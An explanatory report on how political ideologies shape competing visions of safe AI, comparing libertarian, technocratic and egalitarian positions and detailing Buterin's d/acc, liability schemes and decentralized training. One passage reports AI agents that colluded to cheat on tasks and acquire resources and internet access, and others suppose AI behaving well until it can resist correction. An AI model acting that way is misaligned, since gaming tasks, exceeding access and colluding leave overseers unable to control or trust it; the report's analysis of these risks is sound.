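# How political ideology shapes visions of safe AI

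## What makes a vision of safe AI political

A vision of safe AI is an idea of how artificial intelligence (AI) can become part of society without doing grave damage. It covers who builds the technology, who restrains the builders, who benefits, and which dangers take priority. Researchers, companies, governments and campaigners hold conflicting visions, and much of the conflict follows political divisions older than computing. Libertarians trust markets and want power dispersed. Technocrats trust expert bodies backed by a state or a treaty. Egalitarians want to know who holds power over a technology and who bears its burdens. All of them can call what they want "safe AI", which makes it harder to see how little they agree on.

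A dispute from 2023 shows the pattern. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Within days Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter focused on imaginary minds and ignored harm that companies were already doing. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that companies should build AI as fast as they can, and that governments should use it to strengthen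 society's defences against misuse. He worried that alarm about AI would let the largest firms form a protected cartel.

Better evidence would narrow this dispute but not end it. Suppose everyone agreed that the next generation of models had a one in fifty chance of escaping human control. Some people would still see a greater danger in a body with the power to shut down every AI laboratory on earth. Others would ask who sits on that body, and whether its members had any contact with people who had been refused a loan or a job by an automated system.

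### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Scholars of science and technology call shared pictures of this sort "sociotechnical imaginaries". Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in *Containing the Atom* (2009), which compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed containment. In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development", which the state built into its scientific and political practice. Although reactors work the same way in both countries, the two responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of anti-nuclear protest.

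Jasanoff and Kim first defined imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that a nation's scientific and technological projects reflect. In 2015 Jasanoff revised the definition to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She added that these visions draw on a common understanding of the social order that science and technology can bring about and that supports science and technology in turn. In *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles that use the concept, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne point out that the revision allowed companies, social movements and professional societies to have imaginaries, as well as nations. This report uses the everyday word "vision" to mean the same thing.

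Each part of the 2015 definition excludes something. Because a vision must be "collectively held", the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* counts one person's picture of the future only once other people adopt it and start working to make it real. "Institutionally stabilized" requires budgets, agencies or laws, and "publicly performed" requires speeches, strategies and demonstrations. "Desirable" is harder to apply to AI, since so much writing about AI describes futures that the writer dreads. Richter (2026), in *Negotiating the future of AI*, deals with this by saying that states and other powerful actors spend resources to realise an imagined development or to prevent it.

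People who hold a vision of the future, or an "imaginary", believe that this future can be attained and that people ought to attain it. A forecast needs only a belief about what will happen, so someone can predict the year in which superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) will arrive without wanting it to. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, puts this combination of the attainable and the desirable at the centre of its research plan. Its example is the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-Suk, who fabricated results on human cloning. After investigators exposed him, one poll found that nearly 70 percent of South Koreans would still give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to produce human blastocysts from cloned embryos. Jasanoff and colleagues argue that Koreans were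 not ignorant of the fraud but understood the affair through a national hope of protecting Korean technology against foreign competitors.

Visions of this kind, or imaginaries, are less explicit than policy agendas, less tied to single issues and goals, and less politically accountable, according to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*. One example of a policy is a compute threshold, a legal trigger that applies when a developer uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. The vision behind it includes the belief that experts can measure danger in advance and contain it. Voters can repeal the threshold but may never have noticed that belief.

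An ideology is a broader, connected set of beliefs about who should hold power, how people should share goods and what the state is for. These beliefs need not involve technology; a libertarian has opinions about rent control as well as about AI. A vision applies such beliefs to a particular technology and a particular future. Neither a person's ideology nor their vision reliably predicts the other. A religious conservative and a trade unionist can both want a moratorium on superintelligence, and two socialists can disagree about whether automation will free workers or discipline them.

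Richter concedes that the concept of imaginaries is unclear about how they form and how rival ones compete in public, and that researchers use it in very different ways. Two studies reporting "the imaginaries of AI" may therefore have measured different things.

### From the Californian ideology to the AI Act

Critics saw politics in visions of computing well before Jasanoff and Kim coined their term. In 1995, *The Californian Ideology*, an essay by the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, argued that Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs and writers had combined the anti-authoritarian spirit of the San Francisco counterculture with the free-market economics of the New Right. In their account, faith in technology held the two together, because people who expected networks to free everyone did not have to choose between the counterculture's idea of freedom and the New Right's.

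Barbrook and Cameron objected that public money, much of it military, had paid for the computers and networks that the Californians credited to private enterprise. They also objected that the promised freedom reached a prosperous and mostly white class while poorer Americans were left out. The essay is a polemic and does not survey engineers' beliefs, so it cannot show how common the outlook was. People now repeat its objections in debates about AI, where some critics say libertarians overlook the state's role and others say they overlook the poor.

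Governments also promote visions of AI. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) read fourteen documents that set out the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, most of them from 2017 to 2020. They found nearly the same story in all four countries. Leaders first present AI as inevitable, either as a break with all history or as the next step in a glorious national past. They then present it as necessary, because rivals will otherwise pull ahead; in the German version, "the fast beat the slow". Finally, they declare the outcome uncertain and offer to steer it. Bareis and Katzenbach note that the last step conflicts with the first, since an unstoppable force leaves little for a leader to do. The inconsistency is still useful to politicians, because it lets them dismiss the question of whether to build AI while claiming a role in directing it.

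The four governments promised very different futures. American officials under President Trump spoke of free markets, patriotic workers and removing barriers to innovation. President Macron offered a humanist France that would keep technology an instrument of freedom. German ministries linked manufacturing with participation and self-determination, and the Chinese government wanted AI to sense changes in group psychology and help in "effectively maintaining social stability". Bareis and Katzenbach argue that because governments fund these visions, the visions become partly self-fulfilling and hard to abandon.

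It is less certain how far these visions are national rather than those of whoever was in office. Most of the American documents come from one administration, and Bareis and Katzenbach note that strategies change with governments. But they also found President Biden's officials using the same language of technological leadership, which supports reading the visions as national.

The disagreement is just as plain within a single jurisdiction. Bakiner (2023), in *Pluralistic sociotechnical imaginaries in Artificial Intelligence (AI) law*, analysed 302 papers that stakeholders submitted in response to the European Union's draft AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises the results: respondents differed over what AI fundamentally is, whether law can or should guide technology, and how far law should intervene in scientific disputes.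 Different groups of stakeholders also described the problems differently, and they disagreed with lawmakers about what form legal oversight should take. These submissions are stronger evidence than speeches because the respondents were arguing over specific legislation. However, a company's submission may reflect what its lobbyists hope to obtain rather than what anyone there believes.

Debate has continued since the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) note that the EU pairs this binding law with a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which they see as a sign of a structural tension in its approach.

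### Four questions

Four questions bring out the politics in a vision of safe AI: whose power its holders fear, whom they trust to act, what they count as harm, and what evidence they think is enough to act on. The table gives typical answers for the three families, though real people mix answers from different families.

| | Libertarian | Technocratic | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose power do they fear?** | The state, and firms that hide from competition behind its rules | Reckless developers, states in a race, and AI systems that escape control | Big technology companies, and the agencies and employers that use their systems |
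| **Whom do they trust to act?** | Entrepreneurs, users and competing developers | Expert agencies with legal or treaty powers | Affected communities, workers and democratic movements |
| **What do they count as harm?** | Lost progress, lost freedom, monopoly | Large-scale accident or misuse, up to human extinction | Discrimination, surveillance, exploitation, unequal gains |
| **What evidence is enough?** | Demonstrated damage that existing law cannot handle | Expert judgment that a grave risk is plausible | Documented harm, including the testimony of those who suffer it |

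The first two questions are familiar from political theory. The third determines which harms are counted. A cautious rule that delays a medicine can cause deaths, but it appears harmless to someone who counts only the damage that AI does. The cultural theory of risk, an influential account, holds that people fear the dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society. If the theory is right, people's answers to the third question depend on their answers to the first two.

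The fourth question is political as well as scientific because its answer determines who has the burden of proof. The burden falls on those who want restraint if regulators may act only on observed damage, and on developers if they must first show that a system is safe. If a danger might happen once and allow no recovery, the choice between these standards practically decides the case, because evidence of damage would come too late to use.

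### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev's study is the most direct attempt to compare rival visions of AI risk. They chose one manifesto-style text for each of three groups. For those who put existential risk first (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects), they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. For accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible because they think growth and technology solve more problems than they cause, they chose Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). For critical AI scholars, who study the harm that AI does now, they chose the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They asked the same questions of each text under four headings: the promised future, the assumed social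 order, the role of science and technology, and the room left for human choice.

The three want different things from the future. MIRI puts survival before everything else, Andreessen wants unlimited abundance, and DAIR wants technology that marginalised communities help to shape and may refuse. All three are unhappy with the present social order, for unrelated reasons. MIRI blames laboratories that do not take the danger seriously, and expects whoever controls superintelligence to have a short advantage before the systems themselves hold the power. Andreessen believes that builders move society forward, that regulators and sceptics hold it back, and that success in the market amounts to moral legitimacy. DAIR objects to both markets and hierarchies of expertise, and its researchers hold that community members who take part in a study are doing work and should be paid for it.

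They also disagree about science. In MIRI's account, machines take over discovery from humans once they outpace their makers. Andreessen thinks more technology can solve any material problem. DAIR treats research as a political relationship and considers a decision not to build a respectable result.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their preferred remedy. MIRI foresees near-certain catastrophe without an internationally coordinated halt, which it describes as an "off switch". Andreessen rejects determinism but describes free markets as the only way to prosperity and every alternative as bound to fail. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless communities resist from below.

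A warning that disaster will follow unless we act is conditional, like a doctor's warning that an infection will spread if untreated, so it does not imply determinism. Manifestos are also calls to action, so claims of urgency are to be expected in them. The same organisations' technical reports or evidence to legislators might express more doubt and propose more than one remedy. The charge of determinism fits DAIR least well. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that critical scholarship tends to make governance look futile, but in the same passage they say that it favours regulation and has informed the AI Act. The comparison still supports a narrower but useful finding that the three authors disagree about which actors can legitimately change the course of AI, and that none of them gives the others' remedies much chance.

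Three texts are a small sample, and a single investor wrote one of them. By the Harvard programme's test, Andreessen's manifesto expresses an imaginary only to the extent that other people have adopted it and acted on it, which a close reading cannot establish. Oldenburg and Papyshev also look for traces of such thinking in public policy. They see one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, with its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which in their view equates the scale of computation with danger and leaves out labour and economic harm. They see another in President Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. But a similarity between a manifesto and an executive order is not evidence that one influenced the other. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel,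 and they leave the question to future interviews.

Oldenburg and Papyshev propose "pragmatism" as an alternative to dogma. Policymakers would record what AI systems do, test rules in pilot programmes, hold public forums, and revise the rules as results come in. But pragmatism also implies answers to the four questions, as the manifestos do. It requires trust in public authorities to experiment and consult, which Andreessen lacks. It also gives priority to observed outcomes and treats disaster scenarios as hypotheses to test, while MIRI argues that the decisive test could kill everyone. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite nuclear regulators, who tightened their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but they grant that a catastrophe with AI might allow no second attempt and leave open whether the comparison holds. Pragmatism will seem sensible to someone who already thinks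 most AI failures are small and visible, but anyone who doubts that will see it as a decision to ignore the largest risk.

### Beliefs about risk and choices of remedy

Oldenburg and Papyshev sorted the three groups by what each believes about risk and left political views for later research. The three political families differ in whom they would put in charge, so the groups need not match them. In the three chosen texts, though, existential risk matches the technocrats fairly well, as accelerationism does the libertarians and critical scholarship the egalitarians. Oldenburg and Papyshev find central global coordination in MIRI's text, entrepreneurial freedom in Andreessen's and participation from below in DAIR's.

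People with the same hopes or fears about AI can disagree about who should control it. China's strategy papers, as Bareis and Katzenbach read them, express as much enthusiasm for rapid progress in AI as Californian investors do, but assign the work to a planning state. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, the drafters of the EU's AI Act took up the critical scholars' concern with present harm but chose a technocratic remedy of legal categories and official oversight. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, works on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and also on bias and misuse, so one expert institution addresses the concerns of two of the three groups. Someone who expects superintelligence to be lethal in the wrong hands can also oppose central control, on the grounds that a single world authority would be the most dangerous body to control it.

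## Libertarian visions: safety through markets, competition and dispersed power

In libertarian visions of safe AI, concentrated power is the main hazard and competition is the main safeguard. Proponents would rather have many developers, some of them careless, than one authority that decides what anyone may build. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, which leads to three positions. Market accelerationists such as Andreessen think the danger is small. Defenders of permissionless innovation would let people build without asking and make them pay for any damage afterwards. Supporters of "d/acc", a programme that the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed, accept that AI could kill everyone, and want to prepare for it with defensive technology that no central body controls.

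### Market accelerationism

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen argues that economic growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so continued growth depends on technology. He thinks free markets produce it best, because sellers who misjudge their buyers must improve or leave the market. He expects the added intelligence from AI to lead to more cures and fewer car crashes, so he calls the deaths that result from slowing AI down "a form of murder".

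In 2022, two pseudonymous writers, "Beff Jezos" and "Bayeslord", set out the principles of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement. Beff Jezos was later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic. The two writers argued that physics favours systems that capture and use energy well, that life, markets and intelligence are all such systems, and that people should help the process along. They had no particular attachment to biological humans as the carriers of intelligence. But even if the physics is right, the result is not necessarily good, since algae that choke a lake also capture energy efficiently.

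Andreessen is close to this movement. 404 Media pointed out that he put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders in the manifesto and borrowed its language. An important difference is that he insists machines "work for us" and people will always be the masters of technology, though he doesn't explain what would keep them in control.

Andreessen describes techno-optimism as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the manifesto's list of enemies supports Meyer's view, since it includes statism, central planning, regulatory capture and the Precautionary Principle. Andreessen also lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as names for a single campaign of demoralisation, so he rejects both the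 researchers who worry about extinction and those who worry about discrimination.

His views do not represent the whole industry. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, coded fourteen texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, looking for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. The executives varied widely in how much of this trust they expressed. It became more common overall after the launch of ChatGPT, but the differences between the texts also grew.

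### Permissionless innovation

The policy analyst Adam Thierer made "permissionless innovation" a slogan with his 2014 book of that name. Under this principle, people may experiment with new technology unless someone can make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society deals with other problems if they appear. Thierer's model is the American internet of the 1990s, which Congress and the Clinton administration left largely to private developers.

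The case for this default rests on people noticing the harm done by bad products more than the harm done by delaying good ones. If an official approves a product that kills twenty people, newspapers report it, but nobody can name the people who died because a good product came late. Buterin makes the same complaint about American drug regulation and the delays to covid and malaria vaccines.

Someone can favour permissionless innovation without being enthusiastic about AI, because it is a rule about the burden of proof. It works well if mistakes are small enough to correct and the people who make them can afford to pay for the damage. The rival rule is the Precautionary Principle, which Andreessen believes would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. That could be true only of a version that forbids anything not yet proven safe. The version that governments adopted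 at the 1992 Rio summit is much weaker. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

### Buterin's d/acc

A month after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin replied with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shares Andreessen's view of technology's record and thinks that even a ten-year delay usually does great harm. But he makes an exception for AI because he sees it as a new type of mind that could overtake ours, rather than another tool like the printing press or the aeroplane. He writes that a superintelligent system might leave no survivors, whereas even a nuclear war would leave some islands of civilisation.

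The name d/acc is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" comes from an older idea in the effective altruist literature that people can choose which technologies to speed up, and should choose the protective ones. Buterin divides these into four fields. Resilient infrastructure protects people physically, air filters and fast vaccines protect them from disease, and secure software protects computers. The fourth, "info defense", covers cases where people disagree about who the attacker is, as with misinformation. His favourite example is Community Notes, which displays a correction on Twitter when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

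In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains the three parts of the name, defence, decentralization and acceleration, by describing what could happen without each. Without defence, dangerous tools would spread until disaster struck or a strongman offered protection. Without decentralization, the central authority in charge of defence might itself become the danger. Without acceleration, a society that sought safety by standing still would lose to whoever cheated. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends without compulsion. Cheap testers detect the virus in the air, filters have already slowed its spread, and it dies out even though only about 60 percent of people follow the advice to wear masks and stay at home when infected.

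All three positions draw on the argument that regulators lack the knowledge they need, that established firms capture the rules, that concentrated control is the gravest danger, and that many competing AI systems will restrain one another. Andreessen accepts nearly all of it. Buterin doubts that competition alone will keep people safe, and d/acc is his attempt to create the conditions in which it would.

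### Do regulators know enough?

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners cannot run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. Much of this knowledge concerns local and passing circumstances, such as an idle machine or a customer's change of mind. Prices combine it without anyone collecting it. Andreessen makes a stronger version of the argument, writing that the centre "knows nothing". Applied to AI, the argument implies that no agency can foresee how people will use a model, so rules written in advance will restrict the wrong things.

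California's 2024 bill SB 1047 gives this some support, because its threshold for regulation quickly became a poor fit for new AI models. The bill would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. As Buterin notes, the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a top-quality model for about $6 million, and other developers began to shift their spending from training models to running them.

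Hayek's argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because knowledge of those is not scattered. If a new model can help someone design a pathogen, the people most likely to know work for the company that trained it, and an inspector with legal powers could ask them. Prices do not help either, since the victims of an accident take no part in the sale. Hayek accepted this limit in *The Road to Serfdom*, where he wrote that prices cannot account for factory smoke or the damage from deforestation, and that society must find some other way to regulate them. His argument is a good reason for regulators not to dictate how people use AI and for legislators to revise technical thresholds often, but a poor reason to forbid inspection.

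### Who captures the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation in 1971. An industry lobbies harder than its customers because a favourable rule is worth a great deal to each firm but costs each customer too little to be worth a campaign. America's Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, did not admit a single new major airline for four decades. In AI, the worry is that the fixed costs of regulation would favour large companies. A compulsory $20 million test would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up.

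In his earlier essay on AI, Andreessen borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported Prohibition out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from it. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are worried researchers and the bootleggers are executives who want a government licence to keep out competitors. The software engineer Ian Duncan made a similar case in *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026). He worries about cheap AI-assisted hacking and about a handful of companies that use fear to lock everyone else out, and he thinks rogue superintelligence is the wrong concern.

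OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The companies' opposition counts against a simple version of the claim that the largest companies want costly safety rules as a barrier to competitors. Many critics also called the bill a threat to open source, but Buterin disagreed because its cost threshold exempted all but the most powerful models.

Stigler's reasoning also applies to lobbying against rules. Investors in AI gain a great deal from weak regulation, while each member of the public bears a small part of the risk, so the same imbalance can produce rules that are too lax. Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, is one of these investors, and accelerationists now spend heavily on election campaigns. The capture argument is therefore a good reason to exempt small developers and publish the criteria for approval, but it does not show that having no rules would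 favour industry any less.

### Is concentrated control the gravest danger?

Buterin explains the fear of central power with a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a cruel emperor could not watch every village, and he needed thousands of officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI could remove both limits. When Buterin wrote, OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. He fears that a political elite of the same size could use similar tools to control a country. If robots replaced soldiers, nobody would be left to refuse an order to fire, and the regime might never fall.

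This makes permanent tyranny comparable to extinction, because neither can be undone. Which deserves more attention depends on how likely each is, and nobody can reliably measure that. The libertarian argument at least shows that a plan to prevent extinction is incomplete if it creates an authority that nobody could later remove.

Andreessen writes that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels". Buterin objects, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies, so e/acc's free-market doctrine could end in a monopoly on AI. Training an advanced model costs a great deal while serving one more customer costs little, and markets with such costs usually have few firms.

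Some people who fear concentrated power would accept delay to avoid it. In 2023 Buterin asked his followers whether they would rather see a technology too dangerous for general use monopolized or delayed by ten years. On three platforms, and for each of three possible monopolists, a large majority chose delay. His followers are not a random sample, but many share his distrust of central power, and their answer is the opposite of Andreessen's.

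Buterin (2026) turns this argument on companies that care about safety in *Contra Scott on SURA*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander wants to keep open what he calls "plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories race to build a lead over less careful rivals. When AI is about to become dangerous, they pause together, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin thinks that in practice this amounts to the openly domineering plans of those who simply want their side to win, because both groups reason that they are the good ones and must get there first. He appeals to a principle from Alexander's own earlier essays, that people should prefer methods that work better for good causes than for bad ones, and argues that a race for supremacy works equally well for both.

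Plan C's defenders can reply that careless laboratories will race anyway, so careful ones that hold back only give them the lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related point in *AI #197* (2026) that some of AI's new abilities might have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. Buterin's argument is strongest on trust, because every laboratory can call itself the careful one, and rivals who do not believe it have a reason to speed up. He gives all of this only "medium confidence".

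### Can competing AIs check one another?

In the libertarian vision, other AI systems, rather than a central authority, stop a dangerous system. For example, if one company's model tries to break into a bank, the bank's own model detects it. James Madison defended the separation of powers with a similar argument, that the ambitions of people in each branch of government would check those of people in the others. This approach works only if no AI system becomes far more capable than the rest.

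In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin explained how that condition could fail. Suppose two developers have systems with capabilities of 100 and 90. If both double every year, the ratio between them stays the same. But AI may speed up its own development, so that the growth rate rises in proportion to capability. In that case, by the time the leader's system has improved tenfold, the follower's has improved only about fivefold. When the leader's has improved a hundredfold, the follower's has improved about ninefold, and the leader's system is twelve times as capable as the follower's, compared with 11 percent more capable at the start. In the worst case, Buterin said, whoever makes one breakthrough first also makes all the later ones.

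Rival systems might also cooperate against people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that title, describes AI agents that broke loose within OpenAI. Groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. These agents came from one company, so the episode is weaker evidence about systems that rival companies train separately. But it shows that having many AI agents is no protection if the agents work together.

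Even if power were truly balanced between AIs, people could still lose control. Buterin argues that humans are slower and know less than a superintelligent machine, so groups that let their machines decide will outperform groups that insist on human control. Competition then pushes everyone to hand over decisions, even if no AI ever attacks anyone.

The safety of dispersed AI also depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attack has the advantage, even states that only want security have a reason to strike first. Buterin applies the idea to forms of government. Mountains protected Switzerland from invasion, so its cantons could keep their independence. The Eurasian steppe had no such barriers, and he expects places like it to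 end up under the rule of the strongest.

This matters for decentralization because the risk of disaster grows with the number of people who have a dangerous tool. If *n* people have access to it, and each has a chance *p* per year of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a thousand people and a one-in-a-million chance each, the risk is 0.1 percent. With a million people, it rises to 63 percent. If better defences cut each person's chance to one in a hundred million, the risk with a million people falls to about 1 percent. To spread a dangerous tool safely, defenders must reduce *p* about as fast as *n* grows. Andreessen's programme increases *n* and relies on the market to reduce *p*, whereas d/acc focuses on reducing *p* directly.

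The balance between attack and defense differs by field. In software, defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws first, and a repair protects everyone who installs it, although hospitals and water companies often do so late. In biology, a virus copies itself, while people must manufacture and deliver every dose of vaccine. Buterin therefore puts great weight on air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light, which work even against unidentified diseases.

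The balance can also shift quickly. Buterin's defences for computers and privacy depend on cryptography, and in October 2026 he warned that AI could weaken it (Ishtiaque, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, 2026). By December, according to Mowshowitz, the American government and companies including Apple, Google and Amazon were urging a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption.

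Buterin supports his optimism with the examples of smog and the ozone layer, where people repaired the damage that earlier technology had done. They had decades to respond in both cases, but a defence that arrives one generation late doesn't help if the first failure is fatal.

### Liability and its arithmetic

Libertarians who reject rules set in advance usually propose to deter carelessness through liability, which lets victims sue whoever caused the damage. Buterin likes this approach because a law about damage does not need rewriting whenever training methods change. He would place some liability on users, who decide what an AI does, because this would encourage developers to build obedient tools. But users may be poor or anonymous, so he would extend liability to developers and to companies that offer AI as a service. He would also include the owners of any equipment that an AI takes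 over during an attack, which would give power companies, for example, a reason to secure their computers.

Liability works badly for the largest harms because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets has a new model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is 0.1 percent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, but the firm's is only 0.1 percent of $10 billion, or $10 million. If a $50 million safety measure would remove the risk, society would gain twenty times the cost, but a firm that cares only about profit would not pay for it because it would save only $10 million.

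The example also weakens Andreessen's argument that innovation is "inherently philanthropic", which he bases on the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. The firm in the example bears only 1 percent of the expected harm. If most of the benefits of innovation go to strangers, most of the damage may too, and the market will not correct for either.

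One remedy is compulsory insurance. If the firm had to insure for the full trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion, and a sensible insurer would offer a large discount for the $50 million safety measure. However, no insurer could pay out a trillion dollars, so the insurer would be judgment-proof as well, and it would have no record of past AI catastrophes to help it set a price. Governments tend to respond to this problem as the United States did with nuclear power. Since 1957, American law has required reactor operators to carry insurance, but it also caps their liability and leaves Congress to decide what happens above the cap.

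The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. In the example, the firm's expected payment falls $990 million short of society's expected loss. If the firm has a 10 percent chance of a near miss, a court can close that gap by charging $9.9 billion when one occurs, which the firm can just afford. If the chance is only 1 percent, the charge would have to be $99 billion, which would bankrupt the firm before it paid in full. The damages can close the whole gap only if near misses are about a hundred times as common as catastrophes.

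Punitive damages would also give companies a reason to hide near misses. Some failures may come without warning, for example if an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction. If a failure killed everyone, nobody could sue. Governments usually exempt armed forces from safety rules, so liability would also miss the actors Buterin considers most likely to cause a catastrophe.

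In 2025 Buterin therefore described a stronger measure in case liability proved too weak. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that stops working unless it receives three signatures every week, each from a different international body. In an emergency, withholding signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. The signatures would cover all devices at once, so nobody could quietly exempt an army. But any one of the three bodies could switch off nearly all the world's AI hardware by refusing to sign, and that much power in one body conflicts with his support for decentralization. Dobler (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* that by November 2026 he no longer saw any prospect of slowing AI down and feared the result would be safety for the few.

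### Training AI across many sites

Dispersed power requires that people outside the largest companies can build capable models. Companies normally train an advanced model on thousands of chips in one place, because the chips exchange information after every small step and ordinary internet connections are too slow for that. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method for training a model across separate sites with slower connections. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps and sends the others only the overall change. The sites then combine their changes and repeat the process. In their experiments, this reduced communication about 500-fold with little loss of quality.

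The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, with about thirty contributors and machines on three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order was about 1,700 times higher. In 2025 the company again used scattered machines, this time to refine a model of 32 billion parameters by trial and error. But it trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, on 512 chips in a single cluster. The method works, but these projects were far smaller than those of the leading laboratories.

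Spreading hardware across many owners does not necessarily spread control of the model. Contributors to INTELLECT-1 lent their hardware, but one company chose the design and the data. Buterin's recent proposals deal more directly with who controls a finished model. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists split model weights among them, which presumably means that several parties each hold part of a model and none can run it alone. He also favours wider access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and international oversight, the second of which brings him somewhat closer to the technocrats.

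Decentralized training would also make any pause harder to enforce. Buterin's signature scheme covers industrial hardware anywhere, but he deliberately left out consumer devices. If people could train a dangerous model on a million home computers, the scheme would not stop them.

### Which risks come first

Andreessen ranks stagnation first among the dangers, with capture and state control close behind. His firm began 2026 by republishing Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), a podcast conversation about the manifesto, so it evidently still promotes the message. In April it posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (a16z, 2026), a debate between Buterin and Verdon on whether anyone can or should steer AI. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Buterin presented decentralized systems as the answer to concentrated power, while Verdon thought they might be too slow and fragmented to matter. If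 that account is right, Verdon, the best-known advocate of e/acc, is less committed to decentralization than the movement's reputation suggests. Buterin ranks tyranny and extinction together, and treats the harm from delay as a serious reason for caution about rules.

Libertarians tend to discount harms that fall on people other than those who buy and sell AI. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object less to e/acc's faith in technology than to its faith in markets to guide it. They expect the environmental damage from explosive growth to far outweigh any gains in efficiency, because cheaper production usually leads people to consume more. Few libertarians would accept their view that economies should stop pursuing growth for its own sake, but the objection about unpriced damage does not depend on that view. Buterin grants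 much of the objection, pointing out that the ozone layer recovered because governments signed a treaty.

Relying on courts also works poorly when an AI system does small harms to many people. Someone whose loan application an algorithm wrongly rejects may never learn the reason, and a lawsuit would rarely be worth the cost. The cases that reach court would come mostly from people who can afford to sue.

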